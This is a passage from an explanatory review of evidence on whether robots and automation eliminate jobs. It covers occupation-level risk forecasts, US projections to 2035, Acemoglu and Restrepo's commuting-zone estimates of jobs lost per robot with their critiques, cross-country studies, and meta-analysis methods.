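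These are simple averages in which a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), a summary of the same research, adds that total employment rose by 8.4 per cent in the average country. Part of that rise was recovery from the financial crisis.

The risk scores predicted fairly well which occupations would grow slowly. But they cover software as well as robots, and employment fell most among clerical support workers, by 13.5 per cent. Among manual occupations, employment fell for metal and machinery workers and for handicraft and printing workers. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the high-risk threshold, but their employment grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals. Employment also grew faster than average among assemblers, who were near the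 top of the risk list too.

Slower growth doesn't prove that machines were responsible, either. The safer half includes doctors, teachers and engineers, whose numbers could be expected to rise with ageing populations and longer schooling even without automation. Job stability gives a little more support for the idea that risk mattered. For every 10 percentage points of extra risk, the time people had spent in their current job fell by about a month over the seven years, after adjusting for age. The effect was stronger for older workers.

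In 2012, 74 per cent of workers with little education were in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 13 per cent of the highly educated. Even so, their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups. Georgieff and Milanez attribute this largely to the supply of such workers shrinking along with demand for them. The share of people with little education in the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points. Where that share stops falling, the same slow growth in jobs would do more harm. Those who remained had also become more concentrated in the riskiest occupations.

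### The occupations that writers named

Books and papers on automation tend to illustrate the danger with particular jobs. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics review, Michael Handel (2022) collected 27 occupations named in well-known works and checked how employment in each had changed in the United States since 1999. Older computer technology had largely not affected ten of them, so any sudden drop in employment would point to the newer robots and software. The table shows the seven of these ten that involve mainly manual work, beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

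| Occupation | Probability of automation | Change in jobs, 1999–2009 | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapers and groundskeepers | 0.95 | +16.3% | +18.0% | 0.0% |
| Forklift and other industrial truck drivers | 0.93 | −3.8% | +2.7% | +0.8% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 0.92 | +35.1% | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Labourers who move freight and stock by hand | 0.85 | +4.9% | −0.8% | +27.5% |
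| Heavy-truck drivers | 0.79 | −0.5% | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | −2.8% | +5.7% | −0.3% |
| Janitors | 0.66 | 0.0% | +4.4% | +1.2% |
| All occupations | | +10.5% | +10.1% | +6.6% |

(The figures for 1999–2009 leave out the self-employed, so they are only roughly comparable with the later ones.)

Employment did not collapse in any of these occupations. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up showed a machine that supposedly made 350 hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself within a year. Some writers thought such machines might cut fast-food employment by a quarter to a half by about 2030, but fast-food and counter jobs rose by almost a million between 2008 and 2018. Shops had been selling robot vacuum cleaners since 2002, but the number of housekeeping cleaners barely changed.

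Handel points out that the ten occupations together grew by 13.9 per cent, about twice as fast as all jobs. That total overstates how well the manual ones did, because fast-food workers and freight labourers accounted for 86 per cent of the net increase, and four of the seven occupations in the table grew more slowly than employment as a whole. The numbers of cleaners, janitors and forklift drivers had also been flat or falling in the decade before, so their weak employment is better explained by a cause already present in 1999 than by robots that arrived after 2010.

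Landscaping is the only case where growth stopped in the later period. Robot mowers are unlikely to be the reason. Handel cites a co-inventor of the robot vacuum cleaner who doubted that the mowers would adapt easily to commercial properties.

Handel also asked how unusual it would be for 47 per cent of jobs to vanish in twenty years. At about that pace, an occupation loses roughly a quarter of its jobs each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations with 9 per cent of American jobs shrank at least that fast. This is a fair answer to people who used the 47 per cent as a forecast of losses, but it does not address Frey and Osborne's own claim, which was only that machines could do the work.

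The steep declines that did occur included many factory jobs. The number of sewing machine operators fell from 404,000 to 136,000. Jobs feeding and unloading machines fell by 62 per cent, and jobs setting and operating drilling and boring machines by 85 per cent. Handel attributes most of the large contractions to older technologies whose effects took decades to unfold, with trade and offshoring as possible further causes. Writers on automation had mostly overlooked these jobs in favour of ones that newer machines might take next. Handel's employment figures stop in 2019, so they provide little evidence about robots that came into use afterwards.

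### Truck drivers

Truck driving shows how quickly opinion changed. In 2003 it was a standard example of manual work that computers could not do. By 2013 Google's driverless cars were navigating with detailed maps of the roads, and Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers' jobs a 0.79 probability of being computerised.

The classifier calculated the 0.79 for heavy-truck drivers from the nine characteristics, none of which measures how hard it is to drive safely in traffic. The Oxford workshop never labelled that job, so the figure isn't an engineering judgement about driverless trucks. The workshop did label taxi, bus and delivery drivers, all as replaceable. Their probabilities were 0.89, 0.67 and 0.69 respectively, a wide spread for jobs that pose much the same technical problem.

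The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States, counting the self-employed, rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 1.96 million in 2018 and 2.03 million in 2019. The increase over the ten years to 2018 was 8.9 per cent, less than the 12.9 per cent the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected. The Bureau projected that growth would slow to 1.5 per cent from 2019 to 2029, bringing the total to 2.06 million. Handel notes that even writers who expected a great deal from automation disagreed about whether trucks could do without drivers entirely.

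Anyone who expected driverless trucks to cut the number of drivers during the 2010s was wrong. The longer-run claim is still open, and total employment is a slow way to test it. If 1,000 driverless trucks were in regular service and each did the work of two drivers, they would displace 2,000 people, or 0.1 per cent of the occupation, and ordinary changes in the amount of freight would hide the loss. Earlier signs would come from the number of trucks running with nobody in the cab, the kinds of road they use and the number of new drivers that haulage firms hire.

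### Official projections to 2035

The US government expects no large loss of manual work in the next ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 per cent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It projects that production occupations, which include most factory workers, will shrink by 0.4 per cent. The Bureau attributes this decline to the continued spread of automated machinery in manufacturing. The previous projections, for 2024–34, put the decline at 1.1 per cent, or about 100,000 jobs.

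Some factory trades are projected to fare much worse than the average. Thirteen of the thirty occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* are production jobs. The bureau projects that by 2035 foundry mould makers will lose 23 per cent of their jobs, people who grind and polish by hand 19 per cent, assemblers of engines and other machines 17 per cent, and sewing machine operators 15 per cent. These four occupations are now small. Together they had about 174,000 workers in 2025 and are projected to lose some 28,000 jobs.

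No driving or warehouse occupation is on that list, which means the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects none of them to shrink by more than about 14 per cent. It projects that employment in the transport and warehousing industry will rise by 3.1 per cent, because people will order more goods online. Across all industries, it projects that employment of drivers and people who move materials will rise by 4.1 per cent, or 580,000 jobs, between 2024 and 2034.

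These projections cannot show mass unemployment, whatever robots turn out to do, because the Bureau assumes full employment in the final year. It does this to keep the business cycle from distorting the picture, and the projections can still show people moving from factories to hospitals. The Bureau also assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace. In explaining the 2024–34 figures, it acknowledged that its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change". For the latest round, it says it generally adjusts for new technology cautiously, for example when there is convincing evidence of a lasting structural change.

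The Bureau's projections are therefore a reasonable guide to what will happen if robots keep spreading as they have in the past. They are not evidence against a forecast that more capable robots will spread faster, because the Bureau assumes they will not. Frey and Osborne made a related complaint, that the projections lag behind technology.

The Bureau projected that the economy would add 15.3 million jobs in 2008–18, but it added 10.0 million. The projection was much closer for the occupations that Handel studied, which together had 33.5 million jobs in 2018, compared with a projected 33.6 million. He concludes that there is no sign that the Bureau systematically underestimates job losses.

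That total was nearly perfect because large errors cancelled out. The Bureau expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3 per cent, but it fell by 41 per cent. It overestimated the number of landscapers by 218,000. Its biggest error about manual work was to underestimate the number of labourers who move freight and stock by hand by 655,000, having projected a slight decline just as online shopping took off. That error is more than six times the total job loss in the 2024–34 projections for all production occupations.

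## The first estimates of jobs lost per robot in the United States, 2017–2020

Employment in an occupation changes for many reasons, so comparing forecasts with job counts cannot show how many jobs robots have eliminated. To isolate the effect of robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local areas in the United States in a working paper of March 2017. In the final version, published in 2020, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio, the share of working-age people with a job, by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The employment effect is equivalent to 3.3 fewer jobs for each robot.

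The estimate depends on a comparison of places and on a less well-supported model of how those places affect one another.

### Predicting where the robots went

Employment could fall most in the places with the most robots without robots being the cause. Detroit has many robots because it makes cars, and a slump in car sales would reduce employment there even if the factories had no robots. Carmakers may also have bought robots because their unions had pushed up wages, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, and high wages can reduce employment by themselves. Local comparisons were also difficult because the International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, and no local count was available.

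Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore calculated each area's robot exposure, the number of robots it would be expected to receive given its mix of industries:

exposure(c) = Σ ℓ(c,i) × APR(i), summed over all industries i

Here c is the area, a commuting zone, and ℓ(c,i) is the share of its jobs that were in industry i in 1970. APR(i), the "adjusted penetration of robots", measures how many robots the industry added for every thousand workers:

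APR(i) = [M(i,2007) − M(i,1993)] / L(i,1990) − g(i) × M(i,1993) / L(i,1990)

M is the number of robots in the industry in a given year, L is its workforce in thousands, and g is the growth of its output between 1993 and 2007. The part after the minus sign removes the robots that the industry would have bought to produce more in the same way. This adjustment makes little difference because there were few robots in 1993.

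Suppose that car making added 80 robots per thousand workers and metal products added 8. An area with 5 per cent of its jobs in car making and 10 per cent in metal products would have an exposure of 0.05 × 80 + 0.10 × 8, or 4.8 robots per thousand workers. An area of offices and farms would have an exposure close to zero.

Acemoglu and Restrepo averaged the robot figures in the formula over Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. If the same industries took up robots in both Europe and the United States, the likely reason is that robots had become better at those industries' work, rather than something local such as a dispute between Detroit's carmakers and their unions. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might be a poor guide to American factories. They used job shares from 1970 because an area's industries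 at that date could not have been a response to robots that arrived decades later.

They then compared exposure with what happened to employment:

change in employment-to-population ratio = β × exposure + effects of other local characteristics + unexplained remainder

They wanted to estimate β, the change that goes with one more robot per thousand workers. When they used European exposure directly, β was −0.45 percentage points. But each extra robot in the European measure went with about 1.15 extra robots in a similar measure built from American data, so the estimated fall for each additional American robot per thousand workers was 0.45 divided by 1.15, or 0.39 points. Economists call a stand-in like the European measure an instrument.

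### What happened in 722 areas

The comparison covers 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing, and the 722 commuting zones of the continental United States. It runs from 1990 to 2007, to avoid the recession that followed. The employment figures exclude government workers and the self-employed.

American industry had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Many areas had an exposure to robots of 0.27 to 0.67, while some in Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes had an exposure of 5 to 10. Seven of the ten most exposed areas were in Michigan.

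For each additional robot per thousand workers, an area's employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages fell by 0.77 per cent, relative to an area with no exposure to robots. The error range for the employment estimate is about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the wages of people of the same sex, age group, education and race so that the wage figure would not merely reflect who had kept a job.

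They repeated the employment comparison in many ways. The table gives some of the results on the European scale, where the main figure is 0.45.

| Version of the comparison | Fall in employment-to-population ratio, in points |
|---|---|
| Main version | 0.45 |
| Without allowing for Chinese imports or routine jobs | 0.43 |
| Without the ten most exposed areas | 0.57 |
| Every area counted equally, whatever its population | 0.52 |
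| Employment changes in 1970–90 instead of 1990–2007 | 0.0 |

The last row tests whether the exposed areas were already losing jobs faster than other places before the robots came. If they were, the later losses might only have continued that trend. The main version of the test shows no difference between exposed and other areas. Two variants show an earlier fall, of 0.16 points when the most exposed areas are left out and 0.22 points when every area is counted equally, but both margins of error include zero.

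Chinese imports were the most obvious rival explanation, since they grew rapidly in the same years. Allowing for them hardly changed the result, because the manufacturing industries that added the most robots tended to have smaller increases in Chinese imports.

Another adjustment, for the decline of textiles, paper and printing, matters more. These industries used few robots and were shrinking for largely unrelated reasons. Areas that depended on them had low exposure to robots but still lost jobs, which makes the exposed areas look better by comparison. Without this adjustment, Acemoglu and Restrepo's employment estimates would be about 30 per cent smaller.

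### Who lost most

The losses were heaviest in the industries that used the most robots and among machinists, assemblers, welders and material handlers, whose tasks industrial robots do. The employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.57 points for men and 0.34 for women, again on the European scale. Men lost jobs mainly in manufacturing and women mainly outside it.

The fall in wages was clear only below about the 35th percentile of the wage distribution. Among workers without a college degree, the losses reached the 85th percentile. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised that people with master's degrees or doctorates did not gain. No group of occupations gained jobs either.

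About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate would not have reflected most of the job losses. Claims for retirement and disability benefits rose. Some people may have moved away, but the evidence on migration is weak.

Most of the lost jobs were outside factories. Manufacturing accounted for 0.16 of the 0.45 points, and much of the rest was in construction, shops and personal services. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this to lower spending by people who had lost jobs or wages. The same pattern would appear if exposed areas were declining for an unrelated reason. But a general local decline would probably also have reduced income from sources other than work, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2017 that this income did not fall in those areas.

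### How 0.2 percentage points becomes 3.3 jobs

In a group of 1,000 people, of whom 600 work, one more robot per thousand workers means 0.6 more robots. If that lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points, the group loses 2 jobs, or 3.3 jobs per robot. At that rate, the 120,000 robots added nationwide between 1993 and 2007 would have reduced employment by about 400,000.

By the same arithmetic, the local fall of 0.39 points means 3.9 fewer jobs, or 6.5 per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo round this to "about six", while *How many jobs do robots really replace?* (Dizikes, 2020) gives 6.6.

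The estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot includes jobs lost in shops and building firms, minus any jobs that cheaper goods created elsewhere, so one robot does not necessarily do the work of 3.3 people. The loss is relative to what employment would have been without the robot, so it includes avoided hiring as well as layoffs.

The national loss is smaller than the local one because some of the benefits go to other places. Suppose robots eliminate five jobs in Michigan, while buyers in an equally large part of Florida spend what they save on cheaper cars, creating one job there. The gap between the two areas is six jobs, but the country has lost only four.

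Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to estimate how much areas gain from one another's cheaper goods and from shared profits. They took several of its values from other research. For instance, they assumed that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over and cuts the cost of those tasks by 30 per cent. They also assumed that customers switch readily between goods from different areas. They did not know how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, or how fast robot prices rise with local demand, so they chose values for both that made the model reproduce the local falls of 0.39 points and 0.77 per cent. The model then gave national falls of 0.2 points and 0.42 per cent.

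### Why the 2017 paper gave a range

In the working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a national loss of between 3 and 5.6 jobs per robot. The range depends on whether jobs lost outside the factories are counted. If a car plant in Lansing cuts its payroll and a nearby restaurant closes, the restaurant's customers may spend their money in another town, and the restaurant jobs may reappear there. The higher figure counts the whole local decline in employment and subtracts only the gains from trade between areas. The lower figure counts only the decline in the manufacturing industries that use the most robots.

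| Version | Local fall counted, in points | National fall, in points | Jobs lost per robot nationally | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, all local job losses | 0.37 | 0.34 | 5.6 | 670,000 |
| 2017, heavily robotised factories only | 0.20 | 0.18 | 3.0 | 360,000 |
| 2020 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 400,000 |

In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo preferred the higher figure. By 2020 their local estimate had barely changed, but their preferred national figure had fallen by two-fifths, so changes in the model must account for nearly all of that drop. In the published version, they report that reasonable changes to the assumed values make little difference. But they tested those changes within one model, and the revision between 2017 and 2020 shows that a different model can give a substantially different estimate.

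### The weight of the car industry

The car industry had 38 per cent of all industrial robots, and its share of local employment explains 67 per cent of the variation in robot exposure between areas. An area's exposure therefore largely reflects how much of its workforce made cars in 1970, so anything else that happened to car-making areas after 1990 could distort the result.

Economists measure this danger with Rotemberg weights, which show how far an estimate would be off if the data for one industry were misleading. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's main comparisons, the car industry's weight is between 50 and 90 per cent. They acknowledge that their estimates may be sensitive to other shocks to places that make cars.

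Their best reply is to separate exposure to robots in the car industry from exposure to robots in other industries. One more robot per thousand workers went with a fall of 0.46 points when the robots were in the car industry and 0.37 points when they were in other industries, a difference well within the margin of error. Robots outside the car industry therefore seem to reduce employment too, but that estimate is much less certain, with a range of roughly 0.14 to 0.60 points. In the 2017 version, some comparisons based on employers' records gave a similar figure for the other industries, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

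In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to disability benefit claims between 2004 and 2016. The car industry carries 93 per cent of the positive weights in their data. They calculate that the 19 industries provide only about as much independent information as two would.

The margin of error is less reliable if the study's 722 areas differ mainly in how many cars they made, because they are then closer to one test repeated in many places than to hundreds of separate tests. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their margins of error with a method designed for this problem and found no systematic difference. According to Altindag and colleagues, that method works only when there are many unrelated industry shocks, and they got implausibly small margins when they tried it. They conclude that the usual margins can also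 be misleading, and describe this as a limitation of the design that they cannot remove. The true range around 0.39 may well be wider than 0.2 to 0.6.

### Other shocks to the same industries

Using data on robot adoption in Europe rules out causes specific to the United States, but not a shock that hit the same industries in both places. For example, new foreign competition could have both eliminated jobs and driven firms to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that such a shock would undermine their method.

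Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the job losses they attribute to robots were not largely due to industries already being in decline. Declining industries normally produce less, but car making, plastics and chemicals, and metal products added the most robots and also grew fastest within manufacturing, by 2 to 4 per cent a year in value added (output less the cost of bought-in materials). Across industries, more robots went with more output, fewer workers and a lower labour share (the part of income paid to workers), as would be expected if robots displaced workers. The results also held when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for Mexican imports, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea.

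*Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022), a study of European regions, notes that researchers who use the federation's robot data get very similar estimates whether or not they use a foreign stand-in. This suggests that local job losses were not causing firms to buy robots. But a shock common to Europe and America would distort both estimates in the same way, so their similarity can't rule one out.

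National car output could also rise while the towns that made cars in 1970 lost jobs, if carmakers moved work from Michigan to newer plants in other states. Those towns would have high exposure to robots. The result for robots outside the car industry is similar, which makes relocation less likely to be the full explanation but does not rule it out.

Acemoglu and Restrepo say that their estimate could be the joint effect of robots and other technologies that firms adopted with them, such as digital monitoring. In the published study, they found that investment in computers and in machinery generally had a neutral or positive relationship with employment and wages. The harm they found therefore applies to robots, perhaps together with the technologies adopted alongside them, and not to all automation.

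### Rough robot counts

Abraham and Kearney (2020), who reviewed explanations for the fall in American employment, call the data on robot adoption "relatively crude". About 30 per cent of the robots in the federation's figures are not assigned to any industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo divided them among industries in the same proportions as the rest. The federation reported American robots by industry only from 2004, so they scaled up three years of growth to estimate growth over fourteen. The early figures also combine the United States with the rest of North America, though the United States accounts for more than 90 per cent of that market.

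A second way of filling the gap in the data before 2004 gave a local fall of 0.40 points instead of 0.39. Weighting robots by price, rather than counting each one equally, did not overturn the result either. Average prices in different industries ranged only from about $44,000 to $88,000.

It is harder to check whether the robots were where the formula predicted. The best evidence is indirect, since it shows only that exposed areas had more of the specialist firms that install and maintain robots. This supports the predicted pattern but cannot confirm the number of robots in any particular area. Random errors in the American counts should not bias the estimate much, because the European figures are a separate source.

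### Objections to the national figure

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens published the most detailed criticism of the 2017 paper two months after it appeared, in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*. They consider the local estimates high-quality work but reject using them to estimate a national loss, because that step depends on a simplified model that leaves out some of the ways automation creates jobs.

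They object most to the assumption that the economy was in balance in both 1990 and 2007, with everyone who wanted a job at the going wage able to find one. If spending was too low to employ everyone, some of the change in employment had nothing to do with technology. The working paper itself found higher unemployment in the exposed areas, which is a reason to doubt the assumption, because a model in which supply and demand always match excludes people who look for work and cannot find it.

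Mishel and Bivens also question the model's assumption that labour markets are perfectly competitive. If robots replace mostly unionised workers, wages may fall because the union has lost bargaining power, and some people may stop working because of the lower pay. In the model, both changes would wrongly appear as an ordinary response to lower demand for labour.

These objections show that the national figure is uncertain, but not that it is too high. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge that a more realistic model could make the losses larger. If robots shift income from workers to wealthy owners who save more of it, total spending grows more slowly, which hurts employment. Mishel and Bivens would have the government respond by raising demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves advise more caution about the national estimates than about the local ones.

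### Robots' share of the factory jobs lost

American factory employment fell by 2.9 million between 1993 and 2007, from about 16.8 million to 13.9 million. The 2020 estimate of 400,000 jobs lost to robots equals about 14 per cent of that fall. Robots' share of the factory losses was probably smaller, because many of the jobs in the estimate were in shops, construction and services. When the working paper appeared, the economist Dean Baker complained that newspapers were blaming robots for recent manufacturing job losses that they should have blamed on trade.

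Acemoglu and Restrepo's own results support the complaint. They estimate that Chinese imports lowered the employment-to-population ratio of the average area by about one percentage point, 2.5 times as much as robots did. Mishel and Bivens estimate that the effect of imports was four times that of robots in the years after 1999, when imports from China grew fastest. They add that even the highest estimate in the 2017 paper amounts to only about 40,000 jobs lost a year.

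Abraham and Kearney attribute 2.37 million lost jobs to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2018, and about 1.1 million to the 200,000 robots that American firms added in those years. Their robot estimate uses the 2017 figure of 5.6 jobs lost per robot. The published figure of 3.3 would lower it to about 660,000. Both estimates assume that later robots eliminated as many jobs each as those installed before 2007. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their data to 2014, their estimate of the national loss fell to about 2.3 jobs per robot. Altindag and colleagues found no fall in employment in exposed areas over 2004–16.

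The total was small largely because there were few robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that if robots spread as fast as in the more aggressive of two Boston Consulting Group scenarios, the United States would have 5.25 more robots per thousand workers by 2025 and an employment-to-population ratio one percentage point lower. By their conversion, that meant about 630,000 more robots. Even without scrapping any, American factories would need more than sixteen years to add that many at the 2025 rate of almost 38,500 installations a year.

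## Other countries, later years and all the studies pooled

Robots don't appear to have the same effect on jobs in every country. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States throughout the 1990s and 2000s, and one estimate puts Japan's figure at about ten times the American one. Yet most research on Germany and Japan finds no fall in total employment. In China, which now installs more robots than the rest of the world combined, the reported job losses are large.

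### Seventeen countries at once

The first broad comparison, Graetz and Michaels's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, came in 2015, before the American study. It covers 14 industries, most of them in manufacturing, in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. An industry might buy robots because it was booming, so Graetz and Michaels used the fact that robots suit some tasks better than others, which gives some industries more reason to adopt them regardless of their sales.

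In the version published in 2018, they estimate that robots raised annual growth in output per worker by about 0.36 percentage points and lowered the prices of the industries' products. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. Because they compared industries, they could not count the knock-on losses in local shops and building firms, which were a large part of the American total.

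### Germany: factory jobs lost, service jobs gained

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, repeated the American exposure comparison in 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014, using robot adoption in seven other European countries as the stand-in for German adoption. The average area's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers, more than four times the American increase up to 2007. They also used social security records to follow individual private-sector employees from job to job.

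One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.048 percentage points in the share of the population working in manufacturing. About 28 in every 100 residents had a job that the records covered, so a thousand workers correspond to about 3,570 residents, and 0.048 per cent of that number is 1.7 manufacturing jobs per robot. An earlier version of the study, *German Robots*, estimated the loss at two jobs per robot.

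| German jobs | Change per robot | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −3.8 to +0.4 |
| All other sectors | +2.0 | −1.2 to +5.2 |
| Total | +0.3 | −4.0 to +4.6 |

(The ranges use the wider of the two margins of error that the study gives for each estimate.)

All three ranges include zero, so it is far from certain that job gains in services fully offset the losses in factories. The contrast with the United States is firmer, because the equivalent American figure, a local loss of about 6.5 jobs per robot, lies outside the German range for the total. Factories account for roughly 2.3 of those 6.5 jobs, close to the German 1.7. The two countries differ mainly outside the factories, where American employers cut about four jobs per robot and German employers added two.

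Nearly all of the German gain was in firms that serve other businesses, such as computing, cleaning or security firms. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers hardly grew. Some of the gain may be the same work under a different employer. If a carmaker hands its cleaning to a contractor, manufacturing loses a job and services gain one, but the amount of cleaning is unchanged. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged this outsourcing, but did not measure how much.

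More than half of the loss in factory jobs came from plants hiring fewer of the young people who started work after 1994, rather than from layoffs. People who already had factory jobs in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant twenty years later if they lived in an area with more exposure to robots. Three-quarters of this increase came from workers who had changed occupation, usually to better-paid and less routine work.

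The young people were not necessarily worse off. They found more work in services, and in exposed areas more of them had university degrees and fewer had completed apprenticeships. Factory workers who had to leave their plant were the clearest losers. Average earnings barely changed among the people who competed with robots, but those whose plants kept them earned more, while those who had to change plant or industry had significant losses.

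### Japan and China

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito studied Japanese industries between 1978 and 2017 using changes in the price of robots. If welding robots fall in price faster than assembly robots, industries that do a lot of welding have a reason to buy more robots that is unrelated to demand for their products. They found that employment rose where robots spread, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Robotics upon Labour Employment* (Tier, 2022), a dissertation at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Dekle reached the same conclusion for 1979–2012, and attributed it to gains from productivity and wider economic growth that outweighed displacement.

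On their own, Japanese factories look more like German ones. Ni and Obashi found that robots led manufacturers to both create and eliminate jobs, and that they eliminated more than they created. Some of the Japanese evidence also has a measurement problem, because the International Federation of Robotics' figures for Japan before 2001 include single-purpose machines.

Giuntella and Wang applied the American exposure design to Chinese cities between 2000 and 2016 and found large falls in employment and wages. Employment losses were largest among low-skilled workers, men, and people of prime working age or older. In Germany, by contrast, people who already had jobs were largely protected.

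It is unclear whether China's experience is typical of poorer countries. Carbonero, Ernst and Weber compared 43 countries over 2005–15 and found a small loss of employment in developed ones and a much larger loss in developing ones. Fu and colleagues compared 74 countries over 2004–16 and found gains in developed countries and no clear overall effect elsewhere.

Robots can also eliminate jobs in other countries. Faber found that robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexico, presumably because American factories automated work they had previously bought from Mexican factories. A study limited to jobs in the United States does not count those losses.

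### After 2005 the American effect changes sign

Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same 722 American commuting zones from 2005 to 2016, using five-year intervals. Areas with more exposure to robots lost employment relative to others in the earlier intervals and gained it in the more recent ones. Wages followed the same pattern.

Most of the reversal came from the car industry. Chung and Lee argue that digital technology and automation had by then created new tasks in car making as well as raising output per worker. They also found effects on other industries, inside and outside manufacturing. They suggest that carmakers bought more from their suppliers and that higher incomes raised spending generally.

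Other research on the same years does not clearly confirm a reversal. Altindag and colleagues found no fall in employment in exposed areas in 2004–16, which is at least compatible with a reversal. But Borjas and Freeman, using a different method on the same years, found a loss similar to the one Acemoglu and Restrepo found.

In Europe, the effect of robots on employment may have changed over time. Antón and colleagues found a small negative effect in 1995–2005 and a positive one in 2005–15. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024) show in their review and meta-analysis, *Will robot replace workers?*, that the findings of European studies also conflict. Chiacchio and colleagues estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio in six EU countries by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, about half the local estimate for the United States. Reljic and colleagues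 found a positive average effect in European manufacturing, but not in countries on Europe's economic periphery or for manual workers.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

A country that exports what its robots make can sell the extra output abroad, so its factories and their suppliers keep more workers. Germany exports many cars, and its service jobs grew mainly in areas exposed to robots in car making, so Dauth and colleagues suspect a link. Allowing for growing trade with China and Eastern Europe hardly changed their estimate of factory losses, so a trade boom that happened to coincide with the robots is not the explanation. But they did not test whether the robots themselves increased exports. If robots did, some of Germany's gain may have come from carmakers in other countries, just as one firm can add jobs by taking customers from its rivals.

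Dauth and colleagues tested the role of job protection more directly by splitting Germany into areas with high and low union membership in 1993. The tendency of plants to keep their existing workers was twice as strong in the high-membership areas. For each additional robot per thousand workers, factory employment fell by 0.26 per cent in the high-membership areas and by 0.75 per cent in the low-membership areas. The difference is within the margin of error, and they acknowledge that the areas may differ in other ways. Strong unions could explain why German factories avoided layoffs, but they don't explain why service firms hired.

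Where the workforce is ageing, robots may do jobs that employers cannot fill, though the evidence for this is indirect. Benmelech and Zator treat robots in Germany as a response to labour shortages. They found that firms buying robots added workers, while employment fell slightly in the industries and regions most exposed to automation. In Japan, where care homes struggle to recruit, Eggleston and colleagues found more staff in homes that used robots, but with only a single survey from 2017, they could not follow the same homes over time.

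The kind of robot could also matter, because a machine that lifts car bodies may do less harm to employment than one that packs boxes. Borjas and Freeman point out that the federation combines all kinds of robots in one total, so their separate effects can't be estimated. As a rough substitute, researchers can separate robots by the industry that bought them. In Germany, robots inside and outside the car industry reduced factory employment by similar amounts, but only those in the car industry were associated with more service jobs.

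The business cycle may explain the American reversal. Car sales collapsed in the recession of 2008–9 and then recovered, so towns that made cars would have lost jobs in the earlier intervals and regained them later even if robots had no effect. That fits Chung and Lee's finding that the car industry drove the change. The explanation fits Europe less well, because the decade in which Antón and colleagues found a positive effect includes the recession. The recession also cannot explain the difference between Germany and the original American estimate, since Acemoglu and Restrepo's study period ended in 2007 and Dauth and colleagues' conclusions held when they checked a period ending the same year.

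The effect may also depend on how many robots a place already has. Sequeira, Garrido and Santos repeated the American comparison for 1990–2007 but let each additional robot have a different effect from the last. They found a U-shaped curve, in which robots reduce employment at first and increase it beyond a certain density. This would fit the losses in China and the United States, which had few robots at the time, and the lack of an overall loss in Germany and Japan. It would also explain why the American estimate grew when Acemoglu and Restrepo left out the ten most exposed areas. But a few car-making areas determine the upper end of the curve, so anything unusual about them could produce the same shape.

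### How a meta-analysis combines the studies

A meta-analysis collects all the estimates of an effect that researchers can find and calculates an average, usually giving more weight to the precise ones. The studies of robots measure employment in different units, so their results first need a common scale. The meta-analyses of employment use the partial correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated. The result, r, lies between −1 and 1, and zero means no relationship. Tier uses the rule of thumb that an r between −0.07 and 0.07 is too weak to count as even a small effect.

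An average of published results will be wrong if researchers or journals prefer certain findings, which is known as publication bias. Suppose that the true effect is zero and that twenty small studies each get a slightly different answer by chance. If journals accept only the two that show a significant loss of jobs, a reader of those journals will conclude that robots eliminate jobs. The bias leaves a trace, because an imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach significance. Meta-analysts therefore check whether estimates move further from zero as they become less precise:

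r = β₀ + β₁ × standard error of r + unexplained remainder

If β₁ differs clearly from zero, publication bias is likely. β₀ is the estimated effect once the bias has been removed.

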